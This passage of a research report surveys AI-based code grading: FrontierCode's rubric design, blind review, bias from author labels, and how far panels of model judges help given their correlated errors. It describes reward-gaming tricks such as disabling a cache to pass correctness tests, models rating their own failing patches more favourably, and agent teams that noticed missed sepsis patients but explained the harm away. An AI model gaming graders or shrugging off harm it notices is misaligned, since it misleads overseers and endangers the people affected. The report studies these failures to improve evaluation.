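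The author then plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with wrong or incomplete code. Cognition's agent Devin looks for further tricks. For the billing repair, one obvious trick would be to turn off the cache. No customer would see another's bill, and every correctness test would pass, but the website would be as slow as before. If that patch passed, the rubric would need a criterion for speed.

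The author also has to write a valid solution that differs from the official one. In the example, this solution could give each customer a separate cache instead of adding the account number to a shared key. A criterion that required the account number in the key would wrongly fail it. The author should rewrite that criterion to require what the maintainer cares about, which is that customers can't see each other's bills.

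Even a rubric that resists tricks and tolerates alternatives may give almost every patch the same score. The rubric's author therefore writes four different solutions whose scores should be spread between 0 and 100%. If two solutions of clearly different quality get the same score, the weights or the criteria need revising. Lu and colleagues consider this harder than improving ordinary tests. A test only has to separate correct code from incorrect code, while a rubric also has to rank several correct solutions sensibly.

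The same person writes the rubric, the tricks and the calibration solutions, and is likely to overlook the same thing in all three. To reduce this risk, Cognition has an experienced contributor review each task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher gives the final review. Researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves to check whether the grading is fair.

Lu and colleagues use the figure 81% to describe the benefit in two different ways. At the start of the announcement, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives and false negatives. In this report's terms, the first claim covers only false acceptance, while the second also includes false rejection.

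The difference matters because a stricter rubric can easily reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 100 patches and wrongly rejects another 100. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% would leave 119 of the original 200 errors, a reduction of about 40%. Until Cognition clarifies the 81% figure, it is safer to read it as applying only to false acceptances.

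### FrontierCode 2.0 and current scores

The original benchmark has three overlapping sets: all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three, with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Each model attempted every task five times at each available level of reasoning effort, and its published score is the average at its best level. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that kept the sets of 150 and 100 tasks but gave zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution on the internet.

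Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder successor. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria. The official solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1.

Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. An agent that fixes a bug in one place should look for the same bug in similar code. In the billing example, the company might keep annual statements in a second cache with the same faulty key. An agent that fixed only the monthly bills would do what the request literally asked but leave customers exposed to the same bug in their annual statements.

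Cognition also found that code merged by maintainers was not a reliable standard. Its checks often revealed subtle faults in the original projects' solutions, including a security vulnerability in one. The official solution now differs from the merged one in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version.

All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on version 2.0 than on 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 11 points to about 28. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, is newer than that comparison. Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for it, against 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

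Adding blockers would tend to widen the gap between models even if nothing else changed. Suppose one model clears each blocker 95% of the time, another clears each 90% of the time, and the blockers are independent. With seven blockers, the models pass 70% and 48% of tasks. With ten, they pass 60% and 35%, so the stronger model's pass rate rises from about 1.5 times the weaker model's to about 1.7 times. The tasks also became larger and more varied, so it is impossible to say how much of the change in Cognition's results comes from the blockers.

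### Does splitting quality into criteria improve grading?

FrontierCode is based on the assumption that a grader does better with many specific questions than with one general one. The most direct test of this assumption, a study for the research organisation RAND, is evidence against it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods and found that the simplest was the best overall. In this method, which the paper calls a "single rubric", the judge grades the answer in one go on a single scale with a description of each score, not against a list of separate criteria.

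Two of the other methods split the judgment into smaller parts. In "criteria decomposition", a language model turned the scale into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program then chose their weights using artificial examples. In the "list of items", the judge answered yes or no to each item on an experts' checklist, in separate calls, and the method added up the points.

The table compares both with the single scale. The safety answers come from HarmBench, which measures whether a chatbot complies with harmful requests. The biology answers come from BioTAQ, a set of 48 expert questions. Each figure is the average distance from the human grade as a share of the whole scale, so lower is better.

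| Judge | Safety, single scale | Safety, split criteria | Biology, single scale | Biology, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

On the safety answers, splitting made every judge worse, and GPT-4.1's error more than doubled. On student essays, a third set, splitting did less harm, and GPT-4.1 did about equally well either way. On the biology checklist, splitting helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Only Haiku's improvement was large, and with 48 questions, most of the other differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many requirements at once, while larger ones can manage.

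Dev and colleagues suspect that decomposition fitted the artificial examples too closely. The safety question may also have contributed. Whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no matter, and the human grade was the sum of three people's votes on it. If a list gives separate marks for qualities such as relevance or detail, a polite refusal can earn some of them and end up with a middling grade when all three people gave it zero. A blocker prevents this, because marks on other criteria can't make up for failing it. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the rule for combining criteria may matter as much as the criteria themselves.

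The RAND results are also evidence against letting a model revise a rubric without checking the outcome. In another of the five methods, a model rewrote the scale to make it clearer and more structured, and GPT-4.1's error on the safety answers rose from 0.098 to 0.436.

These results undermine the general claim that more criteria mean better grading, but they don't refute FrontierCode. Dev and colleagues tested no code, and they used older judges that don't reason at length before answering. Their split criteria came from a model, while FrontierCode's come from maintainers and often run as programs. They also measured how well a method reproduced an expert's overall grade, whereas a maintainer who asks whether a patch touches forbidden files wants that answer for its own sake. To settle the question for code, researchers would need to have the same judge grade the same patches both ways,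 then compare the results with maintainers' decisions to merge. Neither Dev and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues did this.

A single scale is cheaper because it needs fewer model calls. If a rubric has 20 criteria and each gets its own call, a panel of three reviewers needs 60 calls, compared with three if each reviewer gives one overall grade. A panel can put all the criteria into one call, but then the weaker reviewers have to keep track of them all at once.

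Consistency is the better-supported advantage of separate criteria. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses criteria that each cover one point and make sense on their own. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about a codebase five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Three judges also agreed substantially with each other across 1,306 verdicts.

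Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that misreads a criterion may misread it the same way every time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which one model split rubrics into smaller criteria and reworded selected passages, without using any human grades. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. The procedure could also have assigned criteria to simple programs, as FrontierCode does, but the editing model found no suitable program for any of the 75 criteria across three datasets, including one on health. Code is unusual because so much of its quality can be checked by running something. For criteria that can't be checked this way, a team that rewrites its rubric until the judges agree still has to compare their verdicts with those of its own programmers.

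## What should each reviewer be kept from seeing?

Reviewers may agree that a change is good because it is, or because they all read the same reassuring note about it. Blind review guards against the second case by withholding information from reviewers. A panel can withhold three things, each to prevent a different error.

| What the panel hides | Error it should prevent | How the error could let the billing leak through |
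|---|---|---|
| The author's reasoning | Anchoring: the reviewer starts from the author's conclusion and stays close to it | The agent explains that the month identifies a bill. The reviewer checks that the key contains the month and never asks whether that is enough |
| The author's name | Reputation: the reviewer judges the author instead of the code | The reviewer skims the change because a highly regarded model wrote it |
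| The other reviewers' opinions | Copying: the reviewer repeats an earlier verdict | Reviewer A calls the cache safe, and B and C agree without checking |

### The author's reasoning

The simplest way to hide the author's reasoning is to start a new session, where the reviewer gets the finished code without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 artifacts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

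Song compares the conditions by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A reviewer that reports one of ten real defects and nothing else has 100% precision and 10% recall, but an F1 of 18%. In the billing example, the skeptics' check lowered recall by more than it raised precision, and F1 fell from 60% to 57%. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, although a team may care much more about one.

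The table shows the averages for each condition.

| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after a first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session did significantly better than a second review in the original session. But it beat a single review in the original session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison with a single review matters most in practice, because people who ask a model to check its own work usually ask once.

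The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the single review. Song later found that in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. Without that run, which also had an unusually low F1, the advantage disappeared. Song published the correction, but the older figures still appear in a follow-up paper, which gives the single review 24.6% and reports the difference as significant.

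Even the result that survived depends heavily on one run. In the first run, the new session scored 37.2% and the repeated review 18.7%. In the second, the scores were 25.0% and 22.5%, and in the third they were nearly equal. The model also reviewed the Korean artifacts in Korean in the old session but in English in the new one, which could have favored either session.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for reviewing in a new session. Models wrote patches for real programming tasks and rated how correct they were, and tests determined which patches worked. The study measured the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, where guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new session, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89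 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The figure dropped mainly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

The drop disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in the same conversational formats. A team that tests a reviewer only on other models' code could therefore miss the problem, then use that model to review its own code.

Neither study shows what happens when a reviewer in a new session reads the author's explanation. Starting a new session removes both the explanation and the sign that the model is looking at its own answer, and either change could account for the improvement. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Moon and colleagues described earlier, in which the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more wrong programs. An author's confident explanation may well have a similar effect, so hiding it is a sensible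 precaution.

### More rounds of review

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second round of review, with a chance to ask questions, helps more than a single review in a new session. It used the same 30 artifacts. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them in the author's place, and a new reviewer examined the artifact again with the questions and answers in view.

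Findings rose from 9.3 to 15.2 per artifact, but true findings rose only from 2.64 to 3.03. False findings went from 5.23 to 8.47, and the rest were duplicates. Recall improved from 53% to 61%, while precision fell from 30% to 20% and F1 from 37.6% to 30.3%. (All these F1 scores are higher than in the first experiment because Song changed the program that matches findings to the inserted errors.)

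Song's explanation is that the first round finds the easy errors, and a model asked for new ones then starts inventing them. For one piece of code, the second round produced seven new findings, and only one was true. Some reviewers also began to criticise the conversation instead of the work under review. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were about the author's answers. Song then told reviewers not to do this, but it reduced false findings only slightly.

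A second review that saw nothing from the first round did worst, with an F1 of 26.3%. This score overstates the problem for panels, whose reviewers also can't see each other's work, because Song counts a repeated true finding as an error. Two separate reviewers will naturally report some of the same defects, and a panel merges the duplicates. If each true finding counts once, precision falls from about 34% to 24%, instead of from 30% to 17% on Song's count. This is still a substantial loss for a gain of 9 points in recall, so extra reviews make most sense when a later step removes the false findings.

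### The author's name

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security flaws, and varied only the text around the code. One version attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, and another to a newly hired junior developer. The programmer's reputation had an average effect of 18.4% on the study's measure of how far verdicts moved between reassuring and alarming versions. Most models were more suspicious of code attributed to the junior developer, though some reacted the other way.

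Alarming cues led the models to catch more of the flawed code but also to reject more of the safe code, by nearly the same amount, so the extra suspicion did not make them better reviewers. Models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without finding the flaw. A team therefore can't improve its reviews by telling the panel that a beginner wrote everything. The effects were 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that require an understanding of what the code does as for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The billing leak requires that understanding, because a cache key made from a month doesn't look wrong in itself.

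AI models have reputations too. A small 2026 experiment gave three open-weight reviewers (models whose weights anyone can download) the same code and changed only the "submitted by" label. Each reviewer had to choose between merging the code and testing it first, and was told that a test would take three minutes and a merged bug would waste two hours. The results cover 63 items, each with a correct and a buggy version.

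When code carried no label, Qwen3.6-27B gave merging a probability of about 12%, averaged over correct and buggy code. The label "Claude Opus 4.6" raised this to about 31%. Part of the increase came from having any name, since an invented name added 8 points. Qwen was more likely to merge code under any Anthropic name than under any name from its own family, which ranked last of 12. Names from every family made the reviewer gpt-oss-120b less likely to merge, though names from its own family, OpenAI's, had the smallest effect. The label "an external assistant", which carries no reputation, lowered its probability of merging by 20 points.

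The three reviewers did not rank the names in the same order, and translating the instructions could reverse an effect. With Polish instructions, an invented name made Qwen slightly less likely to merge. It is therefore hard to predict which contestant a visible name would help. The author also lists several limits: the reviewers could not reason before answering, a single model wrote all the code, and the author personally checked only ten of the items. The reviewers also predated the models of 2025 and 2026, so Qwen probably reacted to the name "Claude" rather than to that particular version.

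Even a label that names no model can shift a score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ideas that models had selected from a common list. Each set was labeled as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. In a second test, on research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility, so the direction of the bias can depend on the criterion.

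Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch usually changed its average ratings of insecure patches by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. They describe this as little difference, which seems to contradict the result for story ideas, but as a share of the scale the effect is not much smaller. Both results are compatible with a label effect that is modest on average but large enough to change the order of two close contestants.

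The name of the model that wrote a change can help a reviewer judge it. If one model writes sound code 95% of the time and another 60%, the name is evidence about whether the next change is sound. When a panel ranks models, however, using this evidence is circular, because a model's good reputation would raise the score that is supposed to test it. For merge decisions, a team can use the evidence without showing reviewers the name, for example by sending the weaker model's changes to more of them.

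Removing a label from the instructions may not be enough, because a comment in the code can also name or praise its author. Moon and colleagues found that comments claiming authority generally made judges more favourable to code, while comments suggesting an author of low standing made them less favourable. A panel that hides names therefore has to remove them from comments and descriptions too. This removes the effect of reputation, but it does little to reduce a judge's preference for code from its own model family.

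### The other reviewers' opinions

A reviewer that copies an earlier verdict adds a vote without adding information. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that a previous analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable, verdicts moved by an average of 23.5%, more than when the models were told about the author's reputation. A panel that passes reviewer A's verdict to reviewer B creates much the same situation, although the earlier result in the study did not come from a fellow reviewer.

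Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also mentions a pilot in which one model did the work, a second checked it and a third supervised. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. Song does not rely on the result, so it is weak support for keeping reviewers from seeing each other's conclusions.

The wording of the task had the largest effect in the study by Shahriar and colleagues, at 33.2%. Asking a model to verify that code meets security standards can produce different verdicts from asking it to identify threats. Blinding cannot remove this influence, because a reviewer needs some instruction, but a panel that compares contestants can use the same wording for all of them.

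An agent may also check less if it knows that other agents are involved, even if it never sees their opinions. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Following that work, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility in teams of coding agents in *Aligning AI Teams*.

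In the main experiment, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with two other models the gap was 5 points or less.

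Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team of agents did each of these less often than the single agent. Some agents noticed the harm but left it to someone else or explained it away. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

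This fits diffusion of responsibility, but the experiment did not control which teams ran the checks, so it does not prove that the missing checks caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap. All the agents were Claude models, so the effect may differ in other model families.

Adding reviewers did not consistently bring the team back to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to check the safety of the whole system. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one named agent that was responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it.

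These agents were building a program together, while the reviewers on a panel judge one that already exists. The closest parallel is a panel of specialists like Cloudflare's, where the security reviewer may assume that the performance reviewer will handle a problem with stored data. Making at least one reviewer responsible for the whole change would guard against this. It also seems wise to write each reviewer's instructions as if nobody else will check the code, although the study did not test whether a reviewer works less carefully when it knows that others will check it too.

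### What blinding costs

An author's explanation may contain a fact that the reviewer needs. In the billing example, reviewer C wrongly reported that two servers would overwrite each other's stored bills. The author could have prevented this error by noting that each server has its own cache. But if the author had also written that issued bills never change, reviewer A might have dropped a true finding about corrected bills. Reviewers can't tell from the notes alone which one to believe. Giving them the surrounding code and settings is safer than giving them the author's explanation, because they can check the facts for themselves.

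Hiding the original request is riskier than hiding the explanation, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the request may not know what the change is meant to do. Reviewer C correctly objected that the billing change rewrote an unrelated date function, but C could not have known the function was unrelated without seeing the request. A reviewer without the request can also approve well-written code that solves the wrong problem.

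The evidence for this argument is mixed. In Song's later study, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 37.2% on the ten pieces of code when it had the original request and 29.8% when it did not. But Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing its own code in a new session, scored 34.1% with the request and 40.7% without it. On the presentation scripts, GPT-5.4 also did better without the request. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten artifacts of each type are too few to show whether seeing the request helps.

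The results are also mixed for errors of context, which are faults that would keep an artifact from working in its intended setting. Song found that Claude caught 18% of them in the original session and 13% in a new one with only the artifact. GPT-5.4, however, caught slightly more of them without the request than with it. Many of the inserted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can often spot without knowing what the user asked for. The experiments therefore probably understate how much the request helps a reviewer judge whether a change does the right job and stays within its scope.

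A panel could get some of the benefit of the author's explanation by showing it only after the reviewer has recorded its findings. In the experiment with repeated rounds, reviewers received the author's answers along with an instruction to find new errors, and most of what they added was false or repeated. It would be safer, though none of these experiments tried it, to ask only whether each existing finding still holds given the explanation, and to require evidence from the code before dropping one.

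## How much does adding reviewers help, and how should their votes be combined?

The usual argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and that each voter has the same chance of being right and errs independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to. If the chance is below 50%, a larger group is less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

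If three reviewers each judge 80% of code changes correctly and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With nine such reviewers, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

Independence means that knowing one reviewer misjudged a change doesn't help you predict whether the others did too. Hiding reviewers' opinions from each other prevents copying, but it can't remove a blind spot they share.

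A beta-binomial model shows how much this matters. It gives each change its own chance of being judged correctly, so nearly all reviewers are right about some changes and nearly all are wrong about others. These chances follow a beta distribution. In this example its parameters are 1.2 and 0.3, which keep the average at 80% and produce a correlation of 0.4 between any two reviewers' errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. The chance that all three reviewers are right is (1.2 × 2.2 × 3.2) ÷ (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5), or 64.4%. The chances of the other outcomes are calculated the same way.

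| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 64.4% |
| Two right | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| One right | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| None right | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 82.5% |

With correlated errors, the second and third reviewers add 2.5 points instead of 9.6. When all three reviewers agree, they are wrong 9.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% if their errors are independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because in this model even an infinitely large panel would be right only about 85% of the time.

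### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes measures how much of a panel is redundant:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

Here *k* is the number of reviewers and *c* is the mean correlation between pairs of reviewers' errors. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. The average of *k* independent votes has 1/*k* the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*, so the panel's average varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes.

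With a correlation of 0.4, three reviewers are worth 1.67 independent votes and nine are worth 2.14. Adding more can never raise the total above 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). The formula doesn't account for reviewers' skill, so nine who guessed independently at random would count as nine full votes.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three language inference datasets, with the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the ground truth. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks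 the better of two responses.

Kohli simulated how the panel would have performed if its nine votes had been independent. The simulation used estimates of how often each judge made each kind of mistake on items of low, medium and high difficulty. The table compares its predictions with the real results.

| | Effective votes | Best judge | Panel | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
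| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel's accuracy was 22 points below what independent votes would have achieved on MNLI, and about 7 points below on RewardBench. The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be chance, and lost to it on the other three benchmarks. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate.

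All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than divided ones, since the panel was right on only 63% of the items where the judges disagreed. But unanimity is not proof, and the next section describes a case in which ten reviewers agreed on a defect that did not exist.

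Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer counted as correct is sometimes only the most popular of three, without a majority of the 100 annotators. But ambiguity can't explain the whole shortfall, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for just 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. The models also shared a tendency to see contradictions where people did not.

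Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69%. In the hardware reviews described earlier, by contrast, reasoning before the verdict made weak reviewers more accurate. The tasks are very different, so we can't conclude that reasoning harms a code panel. But a change that helps each reviewer separately could also make their mistakes more alike.

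More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and tried Dawid-Skene, a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A third method, which weighted judges by how their errors were correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

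*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure for a different panel, where ten open-weight judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agree. The paper also shows that treating 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 observations makes a result look more certain than it is, and can make an inconclusive comparison look significant.

### Panels that judge code

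Kohli gives no separate figure for code and warns that errors in code review might be correlated to a different degree. Shu (2026) measured this in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, where seven models from seven companies judged 3,241 short Python solutions without running them. Full sets of tests determined which solutions were correct. The seven judges were worth 2.61 independent votes, so correlated errors are about as serious a problem for code as for language inference.

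The majority vote of the seven judges was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo. Since 80.4% of the solutions were correct, accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate as the panel and more accurate than five of its judges. The least accurate judge rejected 53% of the solutions, although fewer than 20% were faulty. All the judges had to state their verdict first. That format made weaker reviewers too strict in Mahmud's hardware study, so a better prompt might have helped this panel.

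Close votes deserve a programmer's review, but a company that checks only those can miss most of the panel's mistakes. In Shu's experiment, the panel split four to three on 525 solutions (16%) and was right on only 62% of them. In one such vote, it rejected a solution that used a correct formula to count the *n*-digit numbers that start or end with 1, after one judge worked out a different formula and got it wrong. But 370 of the panel's 569 mistakes came with majorities of five to two or wider. A programmer who checked only the close votes would have read a sixth of the code and found about a third of the mistakes.

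Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each task's tests, which could change the panel's verdict only when the vote was four to three. Accuracy rose to 84.3% when the test result replaced a randomly chosen judge and to 85.6% when it replaced a judge on the majority side. The partial tests alone did better, at 87.6%. This comparison favored the tests, because they were part of the set that defined the ground truth and so could never reject a correct solution. Even so, a team with relevant tests has little reason to give them only one vote in seven.

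Adding a reviewer can't lower the recall of a combined list of findings, because the list keeps every defect that anyone reported. The extra false findings may lower its precision, though. When reviewers vote on a verdict instead, a majority can outvote the one reviewer who is right.

Song's study *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the gain from using a second model to review the 30 Claude Opus 4.6 artifacts described in the previous section, which contained 150 inserted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Both results were at the top of their ranges. Across the three runs, the Claude pairs found between 30% and 43% of the errors, and the mixed pairs found between 45% and 57%.

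The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer on these artifacts, not because it was different. On the 29 artifacts with usable results for both pairs, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The two models in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. If they had found errors independently of each other, the pair would have found about 96 of the 150 errors rather than 85. Only a third of the artifacts were code, and on those Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4.

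### When does a panel beat its best member?

One large panel did beat all its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used models at Amazon to check product data, for example whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They created 21 judges by giving three different prompts to one model from each of seven families. The panel's majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Yet the 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, the same as Shu's seven.

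A low number of effective votes therefore isn't enough to predict whether a panel will beat its best member. The next table adds the average judge's accuracy in three of these experiments.

| | Average judge | Best judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (Kohli, MNLI) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Python solutions (Shu) | 73.7% | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Product data (Scarinci and colleagues) | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

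Each panel beat its average judge by 4 to 9 points. Shu's panel gained the most but still scored below its best judge, who was 13 points above average. Its majority vote counted every judge's vote equally. In the product study, the best judge was only 4 points above average, so the panel could beat it.

The product study also favours the panel in how it defines the right answer. Every item came with a label from the system that generated the data, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the labels. The panel was therefore automatically scored as right on those items, and any judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12, which suggests that the panel was wrongly scored as right on about 2% of all items. The best judge would need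 to have been right on roughly half of those items or more to erase the panel's 3-point lead. The lead is probably real, but it may well be smaller than 3 points.

Choosing only strong judges doesn't guarantee a gain either. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, formed all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. When judges debated, every group scored 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than its strongest member did alone.

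### Why the 2024 paper favoured panels

Much of the enthusiasm for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which found that a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, matched human judgments better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the price. Kohli says the later results differ because they compare panels with the best judge, while the 2024 paper compared its panel with the average judge.

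It is right to distinguish the average judge from the best one, but the 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues mainly compared its panel with one large model, GPT-4. It also reported each panel member's score. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with people on whether answers to factual questions were correct, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
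|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 easily but scored about the same as its own best member. GPT-4 was an unusually poor judge on this task, and Verga and colleagues suspected that this was because it used outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the gap. The panel did somewhat better at ranking chatbots, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.778 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4.

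The 2024 results fit the later ones fairly well. A panel usually beats a typical judge and can easily beat a badly chosen one, but it seldom beats the best judge by much. A panel is still useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Finding out requires code with known answers, and a team that has such code should check whether any single judge does better than the panel.

### Does it help to mix model families?

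Kohli found only a small benefit from taking each reviewer from a different company, which is a common recommendation. The mean correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise reports that family, prompt style and training seed do not by themselves explain the shared errors, although family clearly mattered on one of its datasets.

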